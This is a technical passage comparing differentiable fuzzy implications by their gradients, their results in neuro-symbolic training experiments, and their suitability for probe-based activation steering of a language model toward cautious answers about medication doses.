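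All three R-implications (Gödel, Goguen and Łukasiewicz) have zero gradient wherever a ≤ c, which is half of the unit square. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of readings of 0.499 for a and 0.5 for c, where the network is unsure about both but the rule gives it nothing more to learn. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained image classifiers by searching for small changes to an image that break a rule. This search needs a gradient even where the rule holds. They propose an implication on an unbounded scale whose value, written so that higher means truer, is c − a. Both its slopes have size 1 everywhere. A verifier confirmed one robustness rule for 46% of test images with their logic and for none with the fuzzy logics, although the experiments don't separate the effect of the gradients from that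 of the scale.

A gradient that vanishes once the rule is satisfied is useful for steering because the steering then stops. A system that followed the gradient of c − a would keep adding caution to an answer that was already cautious enough.

Under Goguen, the slope in c is 1/a, so the push is strongest when the probe barely detects the condition. At c = 0, the slope is 10 when a = 0.1 and 1.25 when a = 0.8. Van Krieken and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw, yet Rinaldi and Serafini's library uses a stabilised Goguen implication by default. It replaces a with (1 − ε)a + ε, for some small ε, before dividing, which keeps the slope at or below 1/ε. This prevents numerical failures, but a dose reading of 0.1 still produces nearly eight times the push of a reading of 0.8.

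Reichenbach has the best-behaved slopes. According to *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), its gradient vanishes at a = 0 and c = 1. There the text has no dosing content and the answer is fully cautious, so nothing needs correcting. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) discusses shadow-lifting, the requirement that making any one part of an "and" statement truer must make the whole statement truer. The paper leaves other connectives to future work. A natural extension to implications would require both slopes to be positive whenever both readings lie strictly between 0 and 1. Of the five implications, only Reichenbach meets this requirement.

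### Modus ponens and modus tollens

Positive slopes on both sides are only an advantage if both readings should move. Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate the choice with the rule "all ravens are black". Suppose a network looks at a picture and reports a raven that isn't black. There are four possible responses:

- Trust "raven" and conclude that the bird is black. This is a modus ponens correction, which raises the consequent.
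- Trust "not black" and conclude that it isn't a raven. This is a modus tollens correction, which lowers the antecedent.
- Distrust both reports and conclude that it is something black other than a raven.
- Trust both reports and accept an exception to the rule.

The world contains far more non-black things that aren't ravens than ravens, so the modus tollens correction is the best guess if nothing else is known about the picture. But correcting the report to a green apple raises the truth degree by the same amount as correcting it to a black raven, because both make the rule fully true.

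The five implications divide corrections differently between the antecedent and the consequent. Gödel makes only modus ponens corrections. Łukasiewicz always corrects both equally, which amounts to treating both reports as unreliable. Reichenbach follows the two inference rules most closely, since it raises the consequent in proportion to a and lowers the antecedent in proportion to 1 − c.

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, measured how often each kind of correction was right. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images. For the rest, it learned from rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". The researchers had the missing labels and could check whether each correction went in the right direction. The percentages in the table are weighted by the size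 of the corrections.

| Implication | Share of gradient on the consequent | Consequent corrections that were right | Antecedent corrections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 100% | 7% | none made |
| Goguen | 86% | 1% | 97% |
| Łukasiewicz | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Reichenbach | 8% | 85% | 99% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 10% | 88% | 97% |

Antecedent corrections were nearly always right, as the ravens argument predicts. Gödel and Goguen have most of their gradient on the consequent, where almost all corrections were wrong, and networks trained with either were less accurate than one trained without rules. The high figures for Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes slightly overstate their usefulness, because both have strong gradients where the network is already confident. Van Krieken and colleagues suggest that corrections there are likely to be right but teach the network little.

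### Where gradient ascent ends

A single gradient step shows which way each reading moves at first. To find where the readings end up, we can treat a and c as independent variables and follow the gradient until it is zero or a reading reaches the edge of its range.

Under Reichenbach, let u = 1 − c be the missing caution. The dose reading falls at rate u, and the missing caution falls at rate a. So a² and u² both change at the same rate, −2au, and the difference between them never changes:

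a² − (1 − c)² = constant

From a = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the constant is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. The process ends when the missing caution reaches 0 and a = √0.11, or about 0.33. Van Krieken and colleagues describe this case with ravens. The network starts by assigning a fairly high probability that the object is a raven. It ends by assigning a probability of 1 that the object is black, but a low probability that it is a raven.

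If a starts at 0.8 and c at 0.1, the constant is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17. Because it is negative, a reaches 0 first, when the missing caution is √0.17 and the caution reading is about 0.59. The rule is now fully true because the text no longer registers as being about doses, which means the system has removed the reason for caution. The answer has become more cautious, but it is still well short of full caution.

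The sign of the constant determines which of these happens. The constant is positive when a + c is above 1 and negative when the sum is below 1. A blunt answer to a dosing question can easily give a negative constant, because c is low.

The other implications also keep some quantity constant. Łukasiewicz lowers a and raises c at the same rate, so a + c stays the same and the two readings meet at their average. Goguen depends only on the ratio c/a, so following its gradient moves (a, c) along a circle around the origin and keeps a² + c² the same. Under Gödel only c changes, and under Kleene-Dienes only one of a or c changes. The table gives the end points as pairs (a, c).

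| Implication | Stays constant | From (0.8, 0.1) | From (0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | a | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Goguen | a² + c² | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.55, 0.55) |
| Łukasiewicz | a + c | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.55) |
| Reichenbach | a² − (1 − c)² | (0, 0.59) | (0.33, 1) |
| Kleene-Dienes | c if a + c < 1, a if a + c > 1 | (0, 0.1) | (0.6, 1) |

Starting from (0.8, 0.1), Gödel gives the result an operator of the dosing rule would want, even though it is one of the worst choices for training. It raises caution to match the dose reading, which it leaves unchanged. Kleene-Dienes gives the worst result because it changes only the dose reading, so the answer stays just as blunt.

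Kleene-Dienes is also unstable near the line a + c = 1. With c = 0.1, a dose reading of 0.89 leads to (0, 0.1) and a reading of 0.91 leads to (0.91, 1). Reichenbach has the same dividing line, but its end points don't jump there. The same two readings lead to about (0, 0.87) and (0.13, 1).

Under S-implications, "if doses, then caution" and "if no caution, then no doses" are the same rule. Swapping one for the other moves the point (a, c) to (1 − c, 1 − a), its mirror image across the line a + c = 1. Van Krieken and colleagues show that the slopes mirror each other too, so the two corrections are equally strong on the line wherever the slopes are defined.

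Actual probe readings change only through the activations, which can make matters worse. Suppose both probes are logistic, with orthogonal directions of equal length. Under Reichenbach, a small gradient step in activation space from (0.8, 0.1) then lowers the dose reading by about 3.6 times as much as it raises the caution reading. If the step were taken directly on the readings, the ratio would be only 1.1. The caution probe's curve is flatter at 0.1 than the dose probe's is at 0.8, so the caution reading responds less to the same change in activations.

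### When should the antecedent move?

Modus tollens corrections are valuable when the antecedent is a guess and the aim is to improve it, as in training on unlabelled data, where a network that reports a raven may well have misjudged the picture. Van Krieken (2024), in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, adds that researchers have tested these operators in few settings, mainly ones where the statements are probabilistic rather than fuzzy. So the evidence for antecedent corrections applies most directly to readings that express confidence.

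A suppression rule also depends on reversed slopes. In "the answer should not state a specific dose", the reading a describes the answer itself, and the rule is meant to lower it. With c fixed at 0, Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes all have a reversed slope of 1 in a, so the gradient steadily suppresses the behaviour. Gödel and Goguen have a slope of 0, so the gradient can't raise the rule's truth value unless the operator rewrites the rule as "in every case, not A", which gives all five implications a slope of 1.

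The dosing rule is different because its antecedent measures the text. If someone asks how much paracetamol to give a toddler, the question is about doses whatever happens inside the model. Lowering the reading raises the rule's truth value without making the answer safer. It could also do harm if the model uses the same direction to identify the question's topic. As with the smallest correction under Kleene-Dienes, the remedy is to change only c.

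### Holding the antecedent fixed

Machine-learning software has an operation for this, usually called stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant when computing slopes. Applying it to a removes the second term of the steering formula, leaving only the slope in c. The table shows the resulting push for an answer with a caution reading of 0.1.

| Implication | a = 0.05 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.95 |
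|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goguen | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reichenbach | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reichenbach now pushes in proportion to the dose reading a, so a text that is plainly about doses gets a strong push and a travel article that mentions aspirin gets a weak one. The other four pushes do not vary continuously with a. Gödel and Łukasiewicz become identical because they differ only in how they treat the antecedent. Both switch on when a exceeds c. This is a large change for Łukasiewicz, whose strength never changes faster than the dose reading when a system steers by violation or to the required level.

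Kleene-Dienes becomes nearly useless because it gives no push until a exceeds 1 − c. The blunter the answer, the more certain the dose reading has to be. If c = 0.01, even a reading of 0.98 has no effect.

Reichenbach's push also doesn't depend on c. This avoids the weakness of steering by violation, where the push fades as the answer becomes more cautious, but it also means the push continues after the answer is cautious enough. Repeated steps would take caution to 1 for any dose reading above 0, and a weak reading would only slow this down. An operator would need to limit the number of steps or stop when the caution reading reaches the required level.

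*StruMPL* (2026) shows what can go wrong without a stop-gradient. It concerns models that predict several quantities from incomplete labels and correct for the missing ones by estimating how likely each label was to be present. If the gradient can reach that estimate, training pushes it up towards 1, which avoids the correction without improving the predictions. In much the same way, training can satisfy a caution rule by lowering the dose reading.

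*Cascading Circle Loss* (2026), on ranking legal documents by relevance, weights each document's score by its shortfall from a target. For a target of 0.8 and a score of 0.5, the full gradient pushes the score down, because the product of shortfall and score, (0.8 − s)s, is largest at s = 0.4. Treating the shortfall as a constant makes the gradient push the score up, toward the target. A steering system would have the same problem if it multiplied the caution reading, c, by the Łukasiewicz violation, a − c, and followed the gradient of the product. At a = 0.8 and c = 0.5, it would lower the caution reading and make the answer blunter.

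A stop-gradient treats a as fixed in the formula, but steering can still change it in the network. If the steering vector overlaps with the dosing probe's direction, adding the vector changes the dose reading. For example, suppose the probe's direction has length 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the steering vector. A steering strength of 4.4 would then raise the dose reading from 0.2 to about 0.33, and a system that kept re-measuring would steer harder. It is safer to take the reading from an earlier layer that the steering doesn't affect, or to remove the overlapping component from the steering vector.

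### Sigmoidal implications

The Reichenbach implication has a different weakness in training, where the antecedent does have to change. Van Krieken and colleagues call it the corner problem. At a = 0 and c = 0, the rule is fully true, yet the reversed slope in a is 1, its maximum. Most examples in a typical dataset lie near this corner, since most things aren't ravens and most texts don't concern doses.

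Suppose a batch contains 95 gardening texts with both readings at 0.05 and five dosing texts at (0.8, 0.1). About 92% of the total gradient then comes from the gardening texts, and nearly all of that share lowers dose readings that are already low.

Sigmoidal implications reduce this effect by passing the truth degree through an S-shaped curve. In the simpler of the two published forms, the I-sigmoidal implication is

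σ_I(a, c) = [(1 + e^(s/2)) · σ(s(I(a, c) − ½)) − 1] / (e^(s/2) − 1)

where σ is the same function as in the probe formula and s > 0 sets how sharply the curve bends. The other terms stretch the curve so that 0 still maps to 0 and 1 to 1. Both papers print σ with e^x in place of e^(−x), which would make a true rule false and a false rule true. As s approaches 0, the curve straightens and the original implication returns.

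At s = 9, the value that worked best in the 2020 experiments, the curve multiplies both slopes by about 2.3 when the rule is half true and by 0.1 when it is fully true. In the example batch, the gardening texts' share of the gradient falls from 92% to 63%. Van Krieken's thesis also mentions later work that addresses the imbalance with a different loss.

Changing how the rule's truth degrees are combined across examples can also help. Summing their logarithms divides each example's slopes by its truth degree. For Reichenbach, this multiplies the slopes for a dosing text at (0.8, 0.1) by 3.6 and leaves those for the gardening texts almost unchanged. Using the root mean square of the violations scales each example's slopes by its violation, so examples in the corner contribute nothing.

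Each of these methods multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so none of them changes the balance between the two corrections for a single text. Gradient ascent follows the same path at a different speed. A Reichenbach-sigmoidal rule that starts at (0.8, 0.1) still ends at (0, 0.59), so it needs a stop-gradient as much as the plain version does.

With the antecedent fixed, the S-shaped curve is also flat where the rule is almost wholly false. At s = 9, a very blunt answer to a clear dosing question (a = 0.95, c = 0.05) gets a push of 0.22, while a milder breach (a = 0.6, c = 0.5) gets 0.67. The plain Reichenbach implication gives 0.95 and 0.6, which is more sensible for steering because the worse breach gets the larger push.

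## Which implications worked when networks were trained on rules?

Based on the slopes, a network should learn well from rules under the Reichenbach implication and badly under Gödel and Goguen. The first large comparison matched this prediction, but some later experiments gave nearly the opposite ranking. The results also depend on the other operators, on how much weight the rules get, and on which way of satisfying a rule is easiest for the network.

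### The digit experiments

Van Krieken and colleagues ran the founding comparison on the digit task described earlier, in which only 1% of the images (from a collection called MNIST) had labels. The rules also used the network's estimate of whether two images show the same digit:

- If two images both show a zero, they show the same digit (and likewise for one to nine).
- If one image shows a zero and a second shows the same digit, the second shows a zero (and likewise for one to nine).
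- If image x shows the same digit as image y, then y shows the same digit as x.

The training loss combined the usual penalty for wrong labels with a weighted penalty for breaking the rules. Without any rules, the network recognised 95.2% of the test digits. The table shows its accuracy with different implications and the other operators fixed. Adam is an optimiser that, unlike plain gradient descent, adapts the step size for each weight.

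| Implication | Accuracy with Adam | Accuracy with plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal (s = 9) | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Goguen | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Gödel | 90.5% | 90.6% |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text sometimes gives conflicting figures, such as around 97% for Reichenbach in the Adam runs.

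Reichenbach and Łukasiewicz both helped, while Goguen and Gödel made the network worse than having no rules. The experiment doesn't show whether Reichenbach or Łukasiewicz is better, because their order changes between the columns and the gap between them is about the size of the uncertainty in the baseline (0.2 points).

### The gap between Łukasiewicz and Gödel

The slopes of the Łukasiewicz and Gödel implications differ only in the antecedent, which training with Gödel never corrects. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude from the 5.5-point gap between the two that learning from rules requires correcting the antecedent.

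The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of Gödel's missing antecedent corrections, because Gödel also made much larger consequent corrections, most of them wrong. In these runs, the loss summed the logarithms of the truth degrees, which divides each slope by the rule's truth degree. With antecedent a = 0.1 and consequent c = 0.01, the Gödel rule is true to degree 0.01 and the Łukasiewicz rule to degree 0.91, so the push on the consequent is 100 under Gödel and only 1.1 under Łukasiewicz.

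Gödel and Goguen make a better pair to compare because they differ only in the antecedent correction. When a exceeds c, the logarithm of the truth degree is ln c under Gödel and ln c − ln a under Goguen. Both push the consequent up with strength 1/c, and Goguen also pushes the antecedent down with strength 1/a. Adding this correction raised accuracy by 3.1 points with Adam and 3.4 with plain gradient descent. The gain supports van Krieken and colleagues' conclusion, though it accounts for only a little over half of the gap between Gödel and Łukasiewicz.

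Other results support the same conclusion. Across all runs, accuracy rose with the share of antecedent corrections that were right, while its relationship with the share of correct consequent corrections was weak on one task and negative on another. Another network was trained using only the first kind of rule, which mentions digits only in its antecedent and so can never conclude that an image shows a zero. The network still reached 95.6% accuracy, with about 95% of the gradient going to the antecedent.

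### Other operators can matter more

A rule that holds "for all" examples needs an aggregation operator, which combines the truth degrees of many examples into one. Van Krieken and colleagues kept the sigmoidal Reichenbach implication fixed and varied this operator. Accuracy was 96.3% with the sum of logarithms and 96.2% with the root mean square of the violations, but 86.6% with the minimum and 78.2% with the Łukasiewicz operator. Accuracy varied by 18 points across aggregation operators, compared with 6 across implications.

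The minimum passes gradient only to the worst example, which may be a legitimate exception to the rule. The Łukasiewicz version equals 1 minus the total violation, or 0 if the total exceeds 1. In the earlier batch of 95 gardening texts and five dosing texts, the Reichenbach violations add up to about 8, so the aggregate would be 0 and the network would learn nothing from the rule.

The operator for "and" can matter even more. On a related task with pairs of digits that add up to nine, accuracy was 97.0% with the Łukasiewicz t-norm and 20.3% with the product. But the product reached 96.1% on the same task when combined with different operators, so ranking an operator makes little sense without naming the others. Among the sets built entirely from one t-norm, van Krieken and colleagues recommend only the product with the Reichenbach implication.

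### Implication bias

A network can satisfy "if A, then C" by never predicting A. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this tendency implication bias. They define a loss as biased if, for some δ > 0, the slope ∂I/∂a at every a between 0 and δ is negative for at least one value of c. Such a loss can still push the antecedent down when it is already close to 0.

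Under their theorem, a loss is biased if its implication falls as a rises, for some c below δ. This follows almost directly from the definition if "falls" means a negative slope. They apply the theorem to Reichenbach, its sigmoidal version, Łukasiewicz and Kleene-Dienes (which their appendix calls "Gödel"). Goguen also meets the definition, since its slope in a is negative when c is between 0 and a.

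Of the five implications, only the actual Gödel implication avoids the bias, because its slope in a is zero. It also performed worst of the five in the digit experiments, so avoiding implication bias does not guarantee good training.

He et al. demonstrated the bias in a small example, where they trained a network to predict the colour and shape of points in four clusters. In the data, a point was blue exactly when it was a circle, but the network received only the rule "if blue, then circle" and labels for shape. It predicted the colours correctly at first, but after training with Reichenbach it no longer predicted blue for any point. Most points were neither blue nor circles, and training on them lowered the predicted value of "blue" for all points.

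Their remedy, the reduced implication-bias logic loss (RILL), keeps the implication and gives less weight to examples with a low loss. One version ignores losses below a threshold, another squares every loss, and a third squares only those below the threshold. In the batch of gardening and dosing texts, squaring the Reichenbach violations would cut the gardening texts' share of the gradient from 92% to 42%, and ignoring violations below 0.1 would cut it to zero.

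The benefit depended heavily on the task. In one task, photographs from CIFAR-10 (a collection with ten classes, such as cats and ships) stood for digits in sums like 1 + 5 = 06, and the network had one labelled example per class. Accuracy was 19% with the ordinary Reichenbach loss and 83% to 86% with the three versions of RILL. In another task, the rules only linked 100 classes to broader groups, as in "if it is a shark, it is a fish". With one label per class, accuracy was 23.0% without rules, 22.9% with the ordinary loss and at most 23.6% with RILL. The sums are much more informative than these rules because recognising some digits helps to determine the rest.

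RILL wouldn't protect the dosing probe during training. It reduces the influence of the gardening texts, but a blunt answer about doses still has a large violation. With the Reichenbach implication, training on that answer would still lower its dose reading as well as raise its caution reading.

### The Logic Tensor Networks configuration

Logic Tensor Networks is a widely used framework for training networks on fuzzy rules. Its recommended operators follow van Krieken and colleagues' analysis: 1 − a for "not", the product for "and", its dual for "or", and the Reichenbach implication. For "for all" it uses

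1 − (mean of (1 − x)^p)^(1/p)

where x runs over the truth degrees of the examples. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and it approaches the minimum as p grows. *Complementary Notebook*, a tutorial for the framework, uses eight truth degrees ranging from 0.1 to 1. Their average is 0.54, but the formula gives 0.31 at p = 4. The notebook advises against a high p in training, because the gradient then concentrates on a few outliers.

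Some of these operators have unusable gradients when truth values are exactly 0 or 1. If every example is wholly true, the gradient of "for all" is undefined when p is above 1, and the software returns an error value. *Logic Tensor Networks* moves inputs slightly away from such points, and from the corner where Reichenbach's gradient vanishes. It replaces an input x with (1 − ε)x + ε if the problem occurs at 0, and with (1 − ε)x if it occurs at 1. For Reichenbach, the first change applies to a and the second to c. The tutorial suggests ε = 0.00001.

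This adjustment works well in training but could cause a false alarm when checking whether a rule was followed. With a = c = 1, the adjusted Reichenbach implication gives 0.99999, so a system that required a rule weight of exactly 1 would flag a fully cautious answer as a breach. The exact formula is better for evaluating a rule.

Another limitation, according to *logLTN* (2023), is that summing logarithms for "for all" while using ordinary truth degrees elsewhere rules out some formulas, such as "either every text is cautious or every text is short". The paper proposes doing the whole calculation in logarithms.

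### When the network attacks the antecedent

In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained image classifiers on rules such as "if the probability of 'cat' is at least 0.1, 'dog' must be at least as probable as 'frog'". On CIFAR-10, training with the Reichenbach implication raised the share of images that satisfied the rules from 49% to 81%, with no loss of accuracy. They tried 15 weights for the logic loss with each implication, and the best weight ranged from 0.6 for Kleene-Dienes to 10 for Goguen. They warn that a poor choice of weight can make Gödel look better than implications that should outperform it.

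Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, made the test harder by training on altered images. For each training image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that broke the rule as badly as possible. They also used an algorithm that adjusts the weight of the logic loss during training. One set of rules repeated the comparisons between animals and vehicles on CIFAR-10. The other, for MNIST, required that if the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, the even digits other than the correct one must be at least three times as probable as all the odd digits together. The same rule applied with even and odd swapped.

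In the table, "rule kept" is the share of test images for which a search for a rule-breaking change failed.

| Implication | MNIST: rule kept | CIFAR-10: rule kept | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 25% | 37% | 63% |
| Gödel | 89% | 86% | 59% |
| Goguen | 48% | 80% | 53% |
| Łukasiewicz | 99.9% | 97% | 19% |
| Reichenbach | 99.9% | 13% | 13% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 78% | 22% | 14% |

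Reichenbach was joint best on MNIST but nearly useless on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues explain that the network satisfied the cat rule by lowering the probability of "cat", even for pictures of cats. Gödel, the worst implication in the digit experiments, gave the best combination of accuracy and rule-keeping on CIFAR-10. This fits its gradient, which never lowers the antecedent. The paper's table of derivatives shows that Łukasiewicz does lower it, although Flinkow and colleagues write in their discussion that it doesn't.

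MNIST accuracy stayed at about 91% under every implication, but the networks often satisfied the rules by making the "if" part false. Under Łukasiewicz and Reichenbach, the total for the odd digits always reached the threshold and the total for the even digits never did. Under Gödel, each "if" part was false about 95% of the time, so for at least 89% of the images neither total can have reached 0.6.

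The Gödel result is surprising because the implication's gradient does not directly change the antecedent. But both parts of the rule depend on the same ten probabilities, so changing the consequent can also change the antecedent. A steering vector that overlaps with the dose probe has the same effect.

Flinkow and colleagues also tested DL2, a logic designed for training networks, which measures violations on a scale from 0 to infinity. DL2 was the only logic they tested that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 63% to 66%, and the network trained with it followed the rules for 62% of images. They conclude that strong gradients matter more than the logical properties of the operators, and that no single logic is likely to be best for all rules.

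### What a verifier could confirm

A search that finds no rule-breaking image doesn't prove that none exists. Flinkow and colleagues therefore used Marabou, a program that can prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a given range. They trained a very small network to keep its raw score for the correct digit at 3 or more when each pixel changed by up to ε = 0.4, then checked 500 test images. The table shows the share of completed checks in which Marabou confirmed the rule.

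| Training | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 93.0% | 55.3% | 20.5% |
| Fuzzy logic | 92.7% | 52.2% | 9.2% |

The search found no violations in either network trained on the rule, even at ε = 0.4. At that level, Marabou confirmed the rule for only 27 of 293 images under fuzzy logic and ran out of time on 207. This rule has no "if" part, so the experiment can't show which implication is best. It does show that training on a rule can make a network much more robust, even when most images that pass the search remain unproven.

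Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025), in *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, got a more dramatic result with a network that recognises the visible faces of dice and must not predict two opposite faces at once. Marabou confirmed this rule for none of the test images when the network was trained with DL2, the Gödel operators or the Reichenbach operators. When the network was trained with a new logic that replaces sharp corners with smooth curves, Marabou confirmed the rule for all 66 images on which it finished. The test set was tiny, but the result adds to the evidence that the shape of the gradient matters a great deal.

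### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons mostly favour the product operators. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), the product generally performed best among the fuzzy logics, while Gödel and Łukasiewicz lost gradient over part of their range. The lost gradient mattered much less when the rules were only one term in the loss, because the network still learned from its direct predictions. Probabilistic logic did best overall. The product operators treat different ways of reaching the same conclusion as independent, and on one digit-addition task this made training miss the best solution in two of ten runs.

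*Time to Reason* (2026) trained networks on rules about sequences of events, using product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic. On the simplest rules, all three averaged above 99% accuracy in almost all settings. As the rules grew longer, product logic stayed accurate, while results with Gödel and Łukasiewicz varied much more between runs. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) reports that training with Gödel operators can get stuck in shallow local optima and describes adding random noise to the parameters as a remedy.

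There is much less evidence from large language models. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) adds a fuzzy reasoning component to models with up to 72 billion parameters. It uses the product t-norm because that t-norm is smooth and easy to interpret, and leaves a comparison with others to future work. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) builds product operators into the blocks of a transformer. In some layers, training softened crisp logical operators into vaguer ones, as van Krieken and colleagues' analysis had predicted. Neither paper shows which of the five implications would work best in a large language model.

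### Does the ranking carry over to steering?

Antecedent corrections helped most in the digit experiments, but a steering system should avoid them, so the ranking from those experiments does not necessarily apply to steering.

Gödel and Łukasiewicz, for example, were 5.5 points apart in training with Adam, but their gradients are identical when the antecedent is held fixed. At a rule weight of 0.9, the consequent levels they require differ by at most 0.1.

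The Gödel implication pushes at full strength even when the antecedent is barely true. In the digit experiments, most of these pushes were wrong because most pairs of images don't show the same digit. Steering by gradient has the same weakness, for example with a rule about medication doses, because most texts don't concern them.

The CIFAR-10 experiment is closer to steering in one respect, because the rule shouldn't change the antecedent. A picture of a cat should still be classified as a cat, just as a question about doses should still be recognized as one. Gödel and Goguen did much better than Reichenbach in this experiment. But the antecedent was still a prediction that training could change, so this isn't a direct test of steering either.

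Some training methods do treat the condition as given. In Logic Tensor Networks, a guard applies a rule only to examples that meet a yes-or-no condition, so the others contribute no gradient. Flinkow and colleagues do something similar with a rule for a small drone, "if it is pitching down fast and is just above its intended path, pitch up". They turn the "if" part into a range of inputs and only the "then" part into a loss. After training with fuzzy logic, a search for violations of the rule found none in 92% of cases, compared with 0% before, but the controller's average error roughly tripled.

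These methods don't help to choose an implication, because all five implications return c when the condition is fully true. The choice matters only when the condition is partly true, and for steering the condition must also be fixed. None of these experiments used a condition that was both partly true and fixed.

A more direct test would repeat the digit experiments with a stop-gradient on the antecedent. Reichenbach might still do well, because its push on the consequent grows with a. *NeSySpec* (Basciano, Antenori and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason in a system that checks aircraft specifications against photographs. The higher the network's score for the presence of a part, the more strongly the rule pushes the network to base that score on the right area of the image.

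However, gradients don't matter if a system only evaluates the formula, as it does when steering by violation or to the required level. *Complementary Notebook* similarly distinguishes querying the truth of a rule, where all the common fuzzy operators can make sense, from learning, where only some are suitable. Poor training results are therefore not a reason to reject Gödel or Goguen for these two methods, though other problems may be, such as the jump in Gödel's violation when the dose reading passes the caution reading.

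## Does a higher probe reading always produce more of the behaviour?

An operator who writes the dosing rule probably expects a higher dose reading to produce a more cautious answer. Whether it does depends on three steps: the implication turns the dose reading into a required level, a violation or a slope; the system scales that number into a steering strength; and the steering strength changes the text. If each step is monotone, meaning its output never falls as its input rises, so is the whole path. Algebra can show whether the implication is monotone, but only experiments can show whether the effect of steering on the text is, and most of the problems arise in that last step.

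### From the reading to the strength

With the caution reading c and the rule weight r fixed, raising the dose reading a never lowers the required level or the violation. This holds for every fuzzy implication, because I(a, c) never rises with a. The violation is 1 − I(a, c), so it can't fall. The required level is the smallest caution reading that makes the rule true enough. It can't fall either, because a higher a may rule out some of the readings that were high enough before but never adds new ones.

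The slope in c, however, can fall as a rises. Goguen's push is strongest just after a passes c, then shrinks as a grows. The push from the sigmoidal version of Reichenbach can also shrink. At c = 0.05 and s = 9, it drops from 1.25 at a = 0.6 to 0.22 at a = 0.95. The plain slopes of the other four implications never fall as a rises.

Holding c constant matters when comparing two texts. Under Łukasiewicz, a text with a = 0.9 and c = 0.8 has a violation of 0.1, while one with a = 0.5 and c = 0.1 has a violation of 0.4. The first text has the higher dose reading but gets weaker steering, which is appropriate because its answer is already cautious.

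Multiplying the result by a positive maximum strength preserves the order, and a cap only gives the highest results the same strength. However, some settings that look like strengths don't change the effect gradually. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a steering method whose scaling factor has almost its full effect on the model's representations as soon as it is above zero. Varying the number of steered layers changed the representations smoothly. A graded rule that controlled the scaling factor would have behaved like a hard cut-off.

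### An idealised model of steering strength

The dose-response curve relates steering strength to the amount of behaviour in the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived its shape for a simplified language model. They divided the vocabulary into equal-sized, non-overlapping sets of tokens, one for each concept. In their example, the concepts are lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and any token is more likely to come next if it belongs to that concept.

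The network has no attention or normalisation. It stores a freely adjustable vector for each context, and a matrix turns this vector into a score for every token. The analysis assumes that the trained network reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. The steering vector is a difference of means.

Under these assumptions, steering at strength α makes the probability of token z proportional to

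p(z) · e^(αM(z))

where p(z) is its unsteered probability. M(z), which Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the log-odds, is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the target concept minus its average in the contrasting contexts.

For example, suppose an answer about doses can continue with "check" (M = 1), "pharmacist" (M = 2) or "take" (M = −1). The first two words express caution. With made-up starting probabilities, the formula gives:

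| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "check" | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| "pharmacist" | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| "take" | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Both cautious words | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The probability of "check" peaks at about 0.37 near α = 1.5 and then falls, even though it is a cautious word. A token gains probability only while its log-odds are above the current average, and that average rises as steering shifts probability towards tokens with high log-odds. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most tokens rises and then falls, and that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. The target tokens with the highest log-odds keep gaining probability.

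The target concept's total probability always rises with α. It follows a tanh curve, which is S-shaped, although the theorem allows some stretching of the α axis. Other concepts can behave differently. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest log-odds, the theorem's formula takes its probability to zero at both extremes of α. (The accompanying text describes this as a return to the unsteered value, which doesn't match the formula.)

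The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the actual next token. Near α = 0, steering raises it by about

½Vα²

where V is the variance of the log-odds M within a context, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α itself because the trained model is already at the minimum. A weak push therefore costs little, but doubling it quadruples the cost, and no small push is free. That is a reason to leave gardening texts alone instead of giving them a little caution.

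Real transformers also normalise their activations, which changes what happens at very large strengths. Once αv is much longer than the rest of the activation vector, normalisation removes its length and leaves only its direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the next-token scores then approach values that don't depend on the prompt, so a question about paracetamol and one about roses would get the same continuation. Cross-entropy levels off at this point, so the α² growth applies only when α is near zero.

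### Tests on eleven models

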